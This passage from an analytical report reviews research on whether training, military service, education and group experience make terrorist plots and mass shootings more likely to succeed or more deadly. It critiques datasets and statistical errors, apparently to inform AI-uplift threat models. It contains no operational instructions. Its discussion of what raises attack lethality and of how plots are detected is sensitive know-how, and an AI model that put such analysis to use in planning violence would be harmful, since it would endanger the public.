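Those 243 deaths came from only two attacks, however, and for the deadlier one Jordan lists no member who had trained at a camp abroad. A link to an organisation also differs from skill because it can bring people and resources as well as instruction. Police disrupted the independent cells almost as often as the linked ones, which suggests that working with other people itself exposes a plot, whether or not anyone has been abroad.

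Exposure also explains part of the reversal after 2010, but probably not all of it. Jordan found more lone attackers in the second half of the decade than in the first. If that trend continued, plots without a veteran became simpler and easier to carry out, which would raise their execution rate even if police were no better at finding veterans. The plot datasets also leave out anyone the authorities stopped before a plot took shape. If the authorities arrest many returnees at the border, travelling to fight reduces a person's chance of carrying out an attack by more than any comparison of plots can show.

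### Islamic State's cells and the attacks that followed

Islamic State had the means to send fighters back in organised groups. Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016) wrote in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* that the group had thousands of Europeans in its ranks and was exploiting the movement of refugees to move its members. They also predicted that small attacks by individuals would become even more frequent if the group kept losing territory.

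Vidino and Marone recorded 118 jihadist attacks in Europe and North America between June 2014 and September 2022. At least 16 of the 141 attackers had been foreign fighters, and they took part in nine attacks, all in Europe. Their share of attackers peaked in 2015, at ten of 25, and had fallen almost to zero by 2018. *Fear Thy Neighbor*, an earlier report from the same research centre, the Program on Extremism, found that foreign fighters tended to be involved in the deadliest attacks.

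Lethality per executed attack fell along with the number of veterans. The 50 attacks up to May 2017 killed 397 people, about eight each, and the 68 after that killed 90, or 1.3 each. Here the evidence for a veteran effect on L looks strong, and Vidino and Marone think the decline reflects the smaller role of operatives linked to Islamic State. But during the same years the group was losing its territory, leaders and ability to direct attacks, and European police were improving. Any of these could have lowered the death toll even if the attackers had been equally skilled.

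Nine of the 118 attacks caused 77 per cent of the deaths, so they also largely determine these averages. More than half of the attacks killed nobody or only the attacker. Two of the nine took place in the United States, where Vidino and Marone found no attacker with foreign fighting experience, so combat abroad was not necessary for a very high death toll. Several of the 16 veterans attacked together, so they do not provide 16 separate tests.

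Vidino and Marone counted only executed attacks, so their figures leave out any veterans' plots that the police stopped. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2025) used jihadism in Europe to show that common ways of analysing terrorism can give different results for plots and for attacks. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), which describes a dataset that includes foiled plots, likewise argues that counting only attacks may distort comparisons between countries and analyses of what drives terrorism. For example, attacks dropped after 2017, but an analysis for the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Military Academy, found more jihadist plots in Europe in 2018 than in any year before 2015.

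Recent European figures show that detection now stops group plots more often than lone ones. Erik Hacker, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in 2025, counted 73 foiled plots and 21 attacks between January 2022 and March 2025. One person carried out each attack, as in all European cases since early 2019. Of the foiled plots, 42 were meant for a single attacker. By these counts, about a third of the lone plots became attacks and none of the other 31 did. Hacker adds that attacks by cells since 2014 have been significantly more lethal, so group plots again have a higher L but a lower p.

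Veterans have had few chances to affect the recent figures. ICCT's *Terrorist Threat Assessment 2019-2021* (2022) counted 79 foreign fighters who returned to the countries it covered in those years, against 4,020 who had not, some of them dead or in captivity. The lack of attacks by returnees since 2018 is therefore better evidence about A than about what a veteran could do. *Foreign Fighter Returnees*, which covers 230 jihadists who came back to Western countries, reports that most attempted attacks occurred within a year of return. Former soldiers in START's data often plotted attacks much longer after leaving the forces. If a group had sent returnees to carry out attacks, one would expect the attacks to come soon after return, but the same pattern could also mean that skills or anger fade.

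Plots by people who failed to reach Syria give a rough idea of what happens without training. Robin Simcox, also writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, studied 25 such plots in Europe between January 2014 and June 2019. Eight (32 per cent) became attacks, close to the 33 per cent for plots without a veteran in the subtracted counts. Those attacks killed seven people in total. The plotters often acted quickly and with little planning, so the low death toll may reflect haste as much as lack of skill.

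Islamic State has also tried to instruct people who stay at home. In Hacker's data, 20 of the 73 foiled plots involved contact with a "cyber coach", a member of the group who guides an attacker online. Coaching removes the need to travel, as learning from an AI system would, but it still puts the plotter in touch with someone intelligence services may be watching. Data on foiled plots alone are not enough to tell whether police catch coached plotters more often than others.

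## Firearms experience and the death toll of mass shootings

Returning fighters often had an organisation behind them and intelligence services looking for them, so their plots are a poor guide to what skill does by itself. Public mass shootings in the United States are a simpler case because nearly all have a single attacker. Most databases record only attacks that took place, so they can be used to estimate only L, the mean number of deaths per executed attack. If firearms skill makes attackers deadlier, experienced shooters should kill more people on average than inexperienced ones.

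### Grading shooters' proficiency

Much of the research relies on the Violence Project, a research centre that collects the life histories of people who shot and killed at least four others in a public place, excluding shootings that arose from other crimes such as robbery. Its *Mass Shooter Database* covers 202 shootings from 1966 to 2025, which killed 1,446 people, or about seven each. The Violence Project (2020) added a measure of firearms proficiency and announced that "higher proficiency was correlated with more deaths". The announcement did not include the size of the correlation, a margin of error or any sign that the researchers had adjusted for other factors.

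Barnard, Wright-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed in Publicly Targeted Fatal Mass Shooting Events*, used the same database to study 184 shootings between August 1966 and November 2023. Of the 182 shootings with a proficiency grade, 24.2 per cent were by shooters with no firearms experience, 30.8 per cent by shooters with some, 14.8 per cent by shooters with more, and 30.2 per cent by very experienced shooters. So 44 people with no recorded experience killed at least four others, which means an attack on that scale doesn't require experience. The grades don't show how many other inexperienced people tried and killed fewer.

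Barnard and colleagues studied equipment and included proficiency only as a control. They published neither its coefficient nor the death toll for each proficiency grade, so their article doesn't show whether the very experienced shooters killed more people than the others.

Even if the missing coefficient were available, it would show only what proficiency adds among shooters with similar equipment and familiarity with the location, because the model holds both constant. Proficiency and equipment were related in this sample. If experience affects what shooters bring, part of the effect of skill appears in the model as an effect of equipment.

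The article also contains several errors:

- The two columns for very experienced shooters give 15 and 31, which do not add up to the stated total of 55. The second figure should almost certainly be 40, which matches both the percentage printed beside it and the published P value.
- The text gives 55 of 184 as 29.2 per cent, while the table correctly gives 29.9.
- The text defines a mass shooting as one that kills "more than 4" people, but a note to the table says four or more.
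- The P value for age is 0.87. The printed means and standard deviations imply about 0.32, and 0.87 is also the value for a different row, so someone probably copied it by mistake.
- The text presents the main result, 0.72, as a number of additional deaths. It is almost certainly a ratio, because this kind of regression produces ratios and the confidence intervals have the lopsided shape that goes with them.

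None of these changes the overall shares for proficiency, which add up correctly. The last one matters most to anyone quoting the study's main finding.

A deeper problem is how anyone could know the proficiency of 182 shooters out of 184. A newer dataset suggests that such information is usually missing. *Pre-Attack Communications and Behaviors of Mass Public Shooters (PACB-MPS) Database Codebook* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) describes 175 perpetrators, using police files, court records and news reports. It records evidence of military experience for 24 of them, evidence against it for 27, and too little information to tell for the other 124, or 71 per cent. Fifty-three were known to have practised at a formal shooting range and two were known not to have, while the remaining 120 were unknown.

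Among shooters whose military history is known, 47 per cent had military experience. The share falls to 14 per cent if an analyst counts those with unknown histories as civilians. The *Data User Guide and Methodology Documentation* warns users not to read a missing value as a "no".

The Violence Project has a proficiency grade for nearly every shooter, which may mean that its coders treated a lack of evidence as a lack of experience. That could produce a correlation between grades and deaths even if skill had no effect, because reporters and police look hardest into the pasts of the deadliest shooters. Coders who know how many people died may also give deadlier shooters higher grades.

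### Military service and casualties

Military service is a cruder proxy for skill than proficiency, but coding it requires less judgment. Collins (2023), a social-work study in *Policy & Change*, tested whether shooters who had served, or who had disclosed their plans beforehand (known as leakage), caused more casualties. It used the Violence Project's data on 168 offenders from 1966 to 2019, a quarter of whom had served. The regression counted people killed and injured together and also adjusted for age. Collins excluded one extreme case.

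The coefficient for military service was −0.159 (standard error 0.152, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.458 to 0.140). Taken at face value, the estimate means that shooters who had served caused about 15 per cent fewer casualties than the others (e^−0.159 ≈ 0.85), with an interval from 37 per cent fewer to 15 per cent more.

However, the sign of the military service coefficient may be reversed. The coefficient for leakage is also negative (−0.286), and Collins takes it to mean that casualties were lower without leakage. That makes sense only if the software reported the coefficient for shooters who did not leak, as some statistical packages do by default. If it treated military service the same way, −0.159 applies to shooters who had not served. Those who had served would then have caused about 17 per cent more casualties, with an interval from 13 per cent fewer to 58 per cent more.

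Neither version is statistically significant. The study had little chance of detecting a modest effect, because with a standard error of 0.152 it would usually detect a true difference only if that difference were about 50 per cent or more. Collins nonetheless treats as fact that veterans "do not produce more casualties", which is a stronger conclusion than the interval supports.

The published table may contain another error. Its coefficients imply an average of eight or nine casualties per shooter, but Collins reports 13.34. It is also unclear how the regression treated five people who joined the military but did not complete their training.

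Military service may be a weak measure of skill with firearms. Peterson, Densley and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemiology of Mass Shootings in the United States*, reviewed the Violence Project's data up to May 2023, in which 50 of the 194 shooters had military experience. Their service averaged 44 months but ranged from one month to 14 years, and they carried out their shootings an average of nine years after leaving the military. Nearly 90 per cent of those who attacked schools were interested in guns and proficient with them, though most people of school age are too young to have served. Many of the civilians in Collins's comparison may therefore have been as practised as the veterans, which would hide an effect of skill.

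Fourteen of the 50 had won medals for marksmanship. The medals are probably the best measure of skill in the database, because the military awarded them before the shootings, so the death toll could not have influenced who received them. Peterson and colleagues do not report whether these 14 killed more people than the rest. With so few medalists, a difference would have to be large to be distinguishable from chance.

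### Why overrepresentation is not lethality

News reports often cite the number of veterans among mass shooters, then claim that military skills make shootings worse. CBS News' *Maine gunman is the latest mass shooter with a military background* reported that 26 per cent of mass shooters in the Violence Project's data had military service or training, against 7 per cent of American adults. James Densley, a co-founder of the project, told CBS that some military skills, such as proficiency with firearms, "may lend themselves" to mass shootings. Barbara Van Dahlen, a clinical psychologist, added that somebody might want to do great damage but lack the knowledge that a person with a military background has. Many AI threat models make the same assumption. Neither Densley nor Van Dahlen compared the death tolls of shooters with and without military experience.

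The criminologist James Alan Fox gives a lower estimate in Northeastern Global News' *Mass shootings in Michigan, North Carolina paint complicated portrait of military veterans* (2025). He says that people with some military service, though not necessarily combat experience, committed about 23 per cent of public mass shootings. The article also reports that 13.4 per cent of American men have served, which is a better comparison than the 7 per cent because nearly all mass shooters are men. On that basis, people who have served are overrepresented by a factor of about 1.7, compared with nearly four in the CBS figures. The data go back to 1966, when the United States still had conscription, so even 13.4 per cent may be too low a benchmark.

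Veterans' overrepresentation among mass shooters does not show that they kill more people per attack. If veterans carried out 23 per cent of shootings and caused 23 per cent of the deaths, they would be overrepresented but no deadlier than other shooters. Fox suggests that some people enlist because they are "eager to fight", which could explain the overrepresentation. Such a selection effect would raise A, the number of attempts, even if training had no effect. START's finding about extremists with military backgrounds likewise mainly concerned what they intended.

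Skill could still be part of the reason for Fox's figure of 23 per cent, because his definition of a mass shooting requires at least four victims. If veterans were no more likely than other men to attack, they would carry out 13.4 per cent of all public shootings. If their attacks reached four victims twice as often as other men's, they would make up about 24 per cent of the shooters who meet the definition. The same figure could also arise if veterans attacked about twice as often and were no more skilled than other attackers.

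Comparing databases with different entry rules is one way to test whether skill helps attackers reach the death threshold. If it does, veterans should make up a larger share of perpetrators where the threshold is higher. Schildkraut and colleagues require multiple victims, killed or injured, but no minimum number of deaths. In their data, 14 per cent of perpetrators are known to have served in the military, against 26 per cent in the Violence Project's data, which has a higher threshold. We would expect this difference if skill mattered, but it would disappear if only 21 of the 124 people with unknown histories had served. The two databases also cover different periods, and the newer one includes only cases with documented warning behaviour.

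### What a four-death threshold hides

Collins studied only shootings that killed at least four people, as did Barnard and colleagues. This leaves out unskilled attackers who killed fewer, so both datasets understate the difference that skill makes.

The size of this bias depends on how death tolls are distributed. Suppose they follow a geometric distribution, in which each additional death is less likely than the last by a constant factor, and that less skilled attackers kill three people on average while more skilled attackers kill six. Each group's average among attacks that kill at least four is then four plus its original average.

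| | Less skilled | More skilled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean deaths, all attacks | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Share of attacks that kill at least four | 32% | 54% | 1.7 |
| Mean deaths, attacks that kill at least four | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |

Skill doubles the death toll in this example, but a researcher who sees only the last row would find an increase of about 40 per cent. The rest of the effect is in the second row, in the attacks that never enter the database.

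The bias can be worse if the distribution of death tolls is heavy-tailed. Under a power law, a common heavy-tailed form, if skill doubled every death toll, more attacks would exceed four deaths, but the distribution of deaths among those attacks would stay the same. Skilled and unskilled attackers would then have the same average death toll above the threshold, and skill would seem to have no effect.

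Collins's result therefore cannot exclude a large effect of skill. On the second reading of the coefficient, the upper end of the interval was 58 per cent more casualties. In the geometric example, a difference of that size above the threshold corresponds to a true ratio of about 2.4, which is more than a doubling. The comparison is rough because Collins counted injuries as well as deaths. Researchers can fit truncated models, which estimate the hidden part of the distribution from the visible part, but neither article describes doing so. Such models also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, which cannot be checked below four deaths because there are no data there. The recorded death tolls provide little information for fitting them, as at least half of Barnard and colleagues' shootings killed only four or five people.

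Databases that require a minimum number of deaths may leave out many attacks. Peterson and colleagues list the definitions that different databases use. The Violence Project counts 190 shootings from 1966 to May 2023 under its definition. A dataset by Emily Greene-Colozzi and Jason Silva also includes attacks with fewer deaths if the offender's behaviour suggested they intended to hit many people. It contains 494 incidents, even though it stops in 2019.

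The term "completed" can also mislead. *What We Know About Foiled and Failed Mass School Shootings* (Silva and Greene-Colozzi, 2022) defines a completed mass shooting as one with at least four deaths, so an attack that kills three people is executed but not completed. A study of what predicts completion, so defined, mixes p, the share of plots that are executed, with L. *Mass shooting outcomes* (Silva, 2022) compares completed, attempted, failed and foiled shootings from 2000 to 2019, so it at least includes the less deadly cases.

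Data on completed attacks also leave out plots that never became attacks. *Averting Tragedy* counts 194 averted mass public shootings from 2000 to 2019, twice the 97 that were completed. A friend or acquaintance reported nearly half of the averted ones. Those plotters might have escaped detection by being more secretive, but skill with a gun would not have helped them.

### Data without a threshold

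The obvious remedy is to study shootings regardless of how many people they killed. Blair, Sandel and Martaindale (2020) did this in *Correlates of the Number Shot and Killed in Active Shooter Events*, using 250 events that the FBI had identified between 2000 and 2017. The FBI counts any event in which someone actively tries to kill people in a populated area, with no minimum number of victims. The median event had two deaths and the mean was 3.13. A database requiring at least four deaths would have excluded 76 per cent of these events.

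But the study has no direct measure of skill, and nothing on military service, training or practice. Its variables for the attacker are age, sex, race, any tie to the location and the weapons brought. The others describe the place, the time and how the event ended. Blair and colleagues found that both circumstances and equipment were associated with the number of victims. In *Mitigating Mass Shooting Severity*, Yanez (2021) found the same, and found that motivation and the suitability of the target predicted deaths in the Violence Project's data. If skilled attackers choose their circumstances and equipment differently, some of these associations may partly reflect skill, but the studies cannot show how much.

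Adding a measure of training to Blair and colleagues' models would help only if the models were also changed. Their analysis of deaths controls for the number of people shot, so a coefficient for training would show whether trained attackers' victims were more likely to die, not whether trained attackers shot more people. The model of the number shot would be the better place to look for an effect.

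The researchers collected at least two news articles on every event, so someone could code military service where reporters mentioned it. The least deadly events would again be the hardest to code because they receive the least coverage. The FBI's searches of news archives probably missed some of them for the same reason, so even a list with no formal threshold leaves out some failed attacks. Blair and colleagues also excluded six extreme cases, which removes some of the deadliest attacks.

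## Education and technical expertise inside armed groups

Most mass shooters choose their own targets and rely on the skill they already have. An armed group usually decides whom to recruit, how much to teach them, where to send them and what help to give them, and each of those decisions can change the death toll. If commanders give their ablest people the best opportunities, those people will kill more even if their ability makes no difference during the attack itself. Research on groups is still useful because it covers education and technical expertise, on which studies of lone attackers provide little evidence.

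### Education and failed attacks

In *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, the economists Benmelech and Berrebi (2007) studied 148 Palestinian suicide bombers from September 2000 to August 2005. They took most of their information from Israeli Security Agency reports, which include a short biography of each bomber. They used age and education as proxies for skill, and counted anyone who had gone beyond high school as educated, including students who had not graduated.

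Unlike most databases of attackers, this one includes failures. Of the 148 bombers, 42 failed. Only 7 per cent of those 42 were educated, compared with 23 per cent of the other 106, which works out to three people and 24 people. So three of the 27 educated bombers failed (11 per cent), compared with 39 of the 121 others (32 per cent). Educated bombers were therefore about 1.3 times as likely to get as far as an attack.

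Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3 per cent of the time. But if one more of the 27 had failed, the figure would have been about 7 per cent, above the usual threshold. The regressions, which adjust for age, give somewhat stronger results. Education lowered the chance of failure by 15 or 16 percentage points, and each year of age lowered it by 4 or 5.

This is evidence about p, the share of plots that become attacks, but mainly about the last stage of a plot, because a group had already supplied and sent these bombers. The failures also include technical faults, arrests, panic and changes of mind, and knowledge would help with only some of these. The effect of age is even harder to attribute to skill, because a 12-year-old differs from an adult in much more than knowledge. The youngest bomber who failed was 12, and nobody under 16 succeeded.

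The economist Gary Becker, whose hypothesis the study tested, argued that people with good prospects have more to lose, so they will volunteer only for missions that are likely to succeed. The missions with poor chances then go to people with less education. Benmelech and Berrebi treat their result as confirming Becker's prediction and also as evidence that ability matters, but Becker's argument alone would predict the same result even if education taught nothing useful. Groups may also give educated recruits better guides and more preparation, which the regressions don't measure.

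### Assignment and the death toll

Benmelech and Berrebi also concluded that older and better-educated bombers killed more people, at least when they attacked important targets. But armed groups sent these bombers to different targets from the others, which makes it hard to tell whether the bombers' age and education or their targets explain the higher death tolls.

The study classified targets as more or less important in two ways. Each additional year of age raised a bomber's chance of being assigned an important target by 4 or 5 percentage points on the first measure, and education raised it by 13 or 14 points on the second. The paper's abstract reports that groups assigned "older and more educated suicide bombers" to more important targets, but each trait made a difference on only one of the two measures.

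An invented example shows how assigning recruits to targets by education can create a false effect. Suppose every attack on an important target kills eight people and every other attack kills two, whoever carries it out. A group sends 80 per cent of its educated recruits to important targets, but 40 per cent of the rest. Educated attackers will then kill an average of 6.8 people per attack and the others 4.4. Education appears to raise the death toll by more than half, although it had no effect on any attack.

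The usual remedy is to compare attacks on equally important targets. Benmelech and Berrebi did this for the 106 bombers who did not fail, using the first measure of importance:

deaths = a + c × education + d × target + f × (education × target) + other traits

The variables for education and target importance are each either 0 or 1. The effect of education is c at a less important target and c + f at an important one. The estimates were −4.72 for c and 5.90 for f, so educated bombers killed 4.7 fewer people than others at less important targets and about 1.2 more at important ones (5.90 − 4.72).

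The regression implies that, at important targets, educated bombers kill 1.2 more people on average than other bombers. The paper's text gives this figure as 5.9, but that is a misreading, since 5.9 is the difference between education's effect at important targets and its effect at other targets. The paper gives no margin of error for the 1.2 estimate. If the two effects are roughly independent, the estimate's standard error is about 1.7, so the data are consistent with anything from two fewer deaths to four or five more.

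The estimate of −4.72 deaths is not believable either. Bombers assigned to less important targets killed 1.4 people each on average, counting failures. Even if all 42 failures had been heading for such targets, the bombers who did not fail would have averaged only about 3.5 deaths, and education cannot remove 4.7 deaths from an average of 3.5. A straight-line model fits these data badly because many attacks killed nobody and a few killed many people. Even if the estimates were right, education would raise deaths per executed attack only if about 80 per cent or more of educated bombers attacked important targets, and only 53 per cent of all bombers in the sample had such targets.

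The result probably depends on a few attacks. The paper lists the five individual bombers who killed the most people. Three were educated and together killed 63 people, which adds 2.6 deaths to the average for the 24 educated bombers who did not fail. The other two killed 50, which adds only 0.6 to the average for the 82 less-educated bombers. These five attacks therefore account for a gap of two deaths per attack between the groups. Education had no statistically significant effect on injuries, which were more than six times as common as deaths and so less sensitive to a few cases. Benmelech and Berrebi suggest that differences in how serious the injuries were, and in how hospitals and officials reported them, may have hidden an effect.

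The estimate for age is more plausible. At important targets, each additional year of age was associated with about 0.5 more deaths, or nearly four more for a 25-year-old than for an 18-year-old. The estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Age was also the trait that predicted who got an important target, and the yes-or-no measure of importance doesn't distinguish among the important targets. If planners gave older bombers the best of them, the estimate for age would still include some of the effect of assignment.

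Comparing only attacks on similar targets can also remove part of the effect of skill, as adjusting for equipment can in the mass shooting data. Planners may give a difficult target to a capable recruit because nobody else could reach it, and in that case skill affects the number of deaths partly through the choice of target.

### How well can anyone measure education?

Benmelech and Berrebi classed only 18 per cent of bombers as educated, whereas Berrebi had found in 2003 that 55 per cent of Palestinian suicide bombers with known education had gone beyond high school. They suggest that the earlier estimate may have been biased upward because it left out bombers who failed. Leaving them out could have that effect in principle, but it can explain very little of the gap, because only 23 per cent of the successful bombers in the later data were educated.

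A larger dataset gives a figure close to Berrebi's first one. *Are suicide terrorists different from 'regular militants'?* (2020) uses biographies published by Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad to study 1,596 of their dead members, 209 of whom died in suicide attacks. About 56 per cent of the suicide attackers had gone to university or were students, compared with 44 per cent of the other militants.

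The two datasets cover different years, and the earlier one includes other organisations, but Hamas and Islamic Jihad supplied 97 of the 148 bombers in Benmelech and Berrebi's data. Even if all 27 educated bombers had belonged to those two groups, the share would be 28 per cent, half the share in the groups' own biographies. The groups may have exaggerated their members' education, or the Israeli reports may have missed some of it.

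If the errors are random, they make the effect of education on failure and deaths look smaller than it is. But they make it look larger if successful bombers get longer and more flattering biographies than those who failed.

*Are suicide terrorists different from 'regular militants'?* found that ordinary members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had clearly different backgrounds, but that the two groups' suicide attackers were very similar. One explanation is that both groups looked for the same kind of person. They do not seem to have looked for long service. Among the minority of suicide attackers whose length of service is known, the average was 1.9 years in the group's military wing, compared with 3.7 years for other militants. Longer practice therefore does not explain any effect that education had on how effective these attackers were.

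### Written technique and practised know-how

Michael Kenney, a political scientist, interviewed militants and dozens of police and intelligence officials during five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain. Writing in 2010 for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, he used Greek words for the two kinds of knowledge an attacker needs. *Techne* is technical knowledge that someone can write down as explicit steps. It is the same everywhere, so a person can learn it from a manual or in a camp on another continent. *Métis* is know-how that people acquire only by doing, and it varies from place to place.

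*Métis* is a kind of tacit knowledge, and in Kenney's version much of it is local, such as speaking the language and knowing how to live in a city without attracting attention. That would explain why combat experience abroad helped some of the returning fighters in the plot data so little. According to Kenney, veterans of wars in Afghanistan or Bosnia had learned guerrilla warfare, much of which is little use to someone hiding in a Western city.

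His clearest example is the planning of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Two of the hijackers had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but they struggled with daily life in California and could not fill the roles al-Qaeda first gave them. Al-Qaeda then turned to educated men who had lived in Germany for years. In other cases, education was not enough. The doctors behind the failed 2007 attacks in London and Glasgow were far better educated than the petty criminals who carried out the 2005 London bombings, but they had less of the relevant practical skill.

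These examples make the distinction plausible but don't show how much it matters. Kenney chose well-known cases whose outcomes he already knew, which makes it easy to find missing know-how in the failed attacks and local knowledge in the successful ones. A better test would be to rate the plotters' *techne* and *métis* before anyone knew the result, and to include plots that ended early.

Kenney's argument about practice is more useful because it gives a reason to expect *métis* to be scarce. Militants who practise expose themselves to informants, neighbours and the police. If they avoid practice to stay hidden, they make mistakes, which can also attract attention. Better policing therefore reduces militants' skill as well as stopping plots directly. A manual can pass on *techne* without this exposure, and in principle so could an AI system, but reading does not replace practice.

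### Do groups become deadlier with experience?

If practice is so important, an organisation's later attacks should kill more people than its first ones. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) tested this in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, using data on 10,335 attacks by 910 groups worldwide between 1968 and 2008.

They numbered each group's attacks in order, counting attacks on the same day as one. A group's experience, k, was the number of attacks it had carried out so far. They then compared groups at the same k, such as at their fifth attack, regardless of the calendar year. For each k, they looked at the delay before the next attack and the number of people killed.

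Delays shortened dramatically. The median wait was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. A simple formula describes the pattern:

delay ≈ constant × k^(−β)

Clauset and Gleditsch estimated that a group that has carried out twice as many attacks waits about half as long before the next (β = 1.0, standard error 0.1).

Deaths per attack did not change in the same way. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, compared with 5.1 for deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 attacks. The correlation between experience and deaths was −0.024, which is not statistically significant (P = 0.17). Those two values imply a sample of about 3,000 deadly attacks, large enough that even a modest overall relationship should have been visible.

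In the chain from attempts to deaths, more experienced groups had a higher A but the same L. Asal and Rethemeyer (2008), in *The Nature of the Beast*, had already found that larger groups and those with more allies killed more people in total, while a group's age did not matter. Clauset and Gleditsch argue that larger groups kill more people because they have more cells working at once and so attack more often, though their individual attacks are no deadlier.

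In one of their regressions, covering 167 groups, those with more attacks also had a somewhat higher maximum death toll. This does not show that groups improve, because the deadliest of a hundred attacks will usually kill more people than the deadliest of five, even if every attack comes from the same distribution.

The averages of 6.7 and 5.1 also exclude attacks that killed nobody, which made up most of the events in the study's source database. Excluding the least deadly attacks could hide an improvement, as could the four-death threshold in the mass shooting databases.

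### Is a group's experience the same as skill?

A bigger difficulty is that k measures an organisation's experience, and the people who carry out its hundredth attack may never have attacked anyone before. Clauset and Gleditsch's own model implies this, because each attack brings publicity, which attracts recruits, who form new cells that work at the same pace as the old ones.

Suppose a group starts with one cell and each attack brings in enough recruits for one more. After five attacks it has six cells, and after 25 attacks it has 26. The average cell has carried out slightly less than one attack at both points. If it takes four attacks to recruit a new cell, the average levels off at four. In both cases the organisation keeps gaining experience, but the typical attacker's experience soon stops growing. If the model is right, we shouldn't expect deaths per attack to rise with k, even if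 practice makes individual attackers much deadlier.

Clauset and Gleditsch think learning matters less than growth. They argue that if groups also became more efficient, delays would shorten faster than they did and β would exceed 1. But their argument relies on each attack bringing in a constant number of useful recruits. If recruitment slowed while the remaining members improved, the two effects could cancel out and leave β close to 1.

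The averages for later attacks also cover fewer groups, because only 23 per cent of the groups carried out more than ten attacks. A group whose first attack kills many people may provoke a crackdown that destroys it. Such groups would raise the average for first attacks but not for later ones, which could hide improvement among the groups that survived.

For these reasons, a group's attack count is a poor proxy for skill. It might still reflect resources that a group keeps when its members change, such as suppliers, safe houses and written instructions. In Clauset and Gleditsch's data, the average deadly attack does not kill more people as a group's attack count rises. This suggests that these resources do not make such attacks deadlier, or that groups use them to attack more often instead.

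In *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*, Martens, Sainudiin and colleagues (2014) accepted that the number of past attacks does not predict the next death toll. They looked instead at the run of smaller attacks before each attack that killed at least 21 people, and found 549 such runs by 68 groups.

The title of their paper overstates the estimates. Over a run of small attacks before a very large one, with the first small attack set at 0 and the last at 1, deaths per attack followed a curve with a linear term of −1.37 and a squared term of 1.34. The predicted toll fell by about a third of a death by the middle of the run, then rose to 0.03 deaths below where it started. Attacks became deadlier in the second half of the typical run, which might be useful to an analyst watching a group. But the last small attack killed no more people than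 the first, so there is little sign of accumulating skill. Martens and colleagues offer growing ability as only one explanation for escalation, alongside psychological ones such as desensitisation to killing.

### Skill and restraint

All of these studies treat a higher death toll as the sign of a more capable attacker. That makes sense only if the attacker wants as many deaths as possible, and many armed groups don't. Clauset and Gleditsch note that very deadly attacks can bring harsh repression and drive away sympathisers.

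The best evidence comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. *Killing Range* (Asal, Gill and colleagues, 2015) compares the IRA's regional brigades between 1970 and 1998. Because the brigades shared an organisation and a cause, the comparison removes many of the differences that complicate studies of separate groups. The study also measures technical expertise directly instead of relying on schooling or age.

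IRA brigades with more technical expertise killed fewer civilians in their bombings and more of the people the IRA considered high-value targets. Avoiding civilian deaths was one of the IRA's strategic goals, so the expert brigades came closer to what the organisation wanted.

A study that counted only total deaths could miss this. In a hypothetical case, two brigades carry out ten attacks each. The inexpert brigade kills eight civilians and two intended targets, while the expert brigade kills two civilians and six intended targets. Deaths per executed attack are 1.0 for the inexpert brigade and 0.8 for the expert one. By that measure skill made the attacks less lethal, although it tripled the number of intended targets killed. Expertise gave the second brigade more control over whom it killed, and a group that wanted a high death toll could use such control to kill more people.

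Factors other than expertise also changed the death toll. *Killing Range* found that brigades killed more people, including more civilians, where the security forces had killed innocent Catholics in the same county. Anger or recruitment explains this more easily than skill does. When the security forces killed IRA members, the brigade's bombings killed fewer people, but the brigade was more likely to kill at least one civilian in a given year. It may have lost some of its more careful members, or it may have acted in haste under pressure.

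The IRA's experts may also have worked in different conditions from other members, which would be the assignment problem at the level of the brigade. If the organisation placed them where there were many soldiers and few civilians, expertise would be associated with fewer civilian deaths even if it had no effect on the number killed.

*Ideology and civilian victimization in civil war* (Ahmadov and Hughes, 2017) analysed deaths in Northern Ireland from 1969 to 2005 and found that a group's ideology was the most robust predictor of whether it killed civilians. Republican groups, including the IRA, were more likely to target combatants, while unionist groups were more likely to target civilians. The IRA result may therefore not hold for a group with different aims, and it gives no reason to expect restraint from someone who wants to kill indiscriminately.

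Research on leaders also suggests that aims matter. Doctor, Hunter and Ligon found that groups killed fewer people in terrorist attacks when their leaders had formal military training, which is hard to explain if training mainly adds ability. The researchers attribute restraint to formal training, and restraint concerns what leaders choose to do rather than how well they can do it. According to CREST, the data cover leaders who were active between 1989 and 2013 and count each group once per year.

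Another possible reason for the result is that people with formal training are more likely to lead groups that can fight an army directly. Such groups have less need to attack civilians, and the soldiers they kill in battle would not count as victims of terrorism. They could therefore cause fewer deaths from terrorism but more deaths overall. The finding also comes from wars, where leaders can restrain the fighters they command. It may not apply to someone who plans an attack alone, with no commander and perhaps no military training.

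## Why a few very large attacks dominate the estimates

A few attacks strongly influenced the findings on both Palestinian suicide bombers and jihadists in the West. A few attacks normally cause a large share of terrorism deaths, so any estimate of L, the mean number of deaths per executed attack, is unstable.

### The power law

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, examined 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide since 1968. They found that the larger death tolls followed a power law, a pattern that Lewis Fry Richardson had found in wars decades earlier:

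Pr(x) ∝ x^(−α), for x ≥ x_min

In this formula x is the number of people killed, x_min is the death toll at which the pattern begins, and α is the exponent. The lower α is, the more common very large attacks are. Of the attacks above x_min, the share that kill at least x people is:

share of attacks = (x ÷ x_min)^(1 − α)

Clauset and colleagues estimated α at 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06, from the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. At that value, doubling the death toll divides the share of attacks that kill at least that many people by about 2.6, so for every 100 attacks that kill at least 50 people, about 38 kill at least 100. By their calculation, if Americans' heights followed a power law but kept their actual average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

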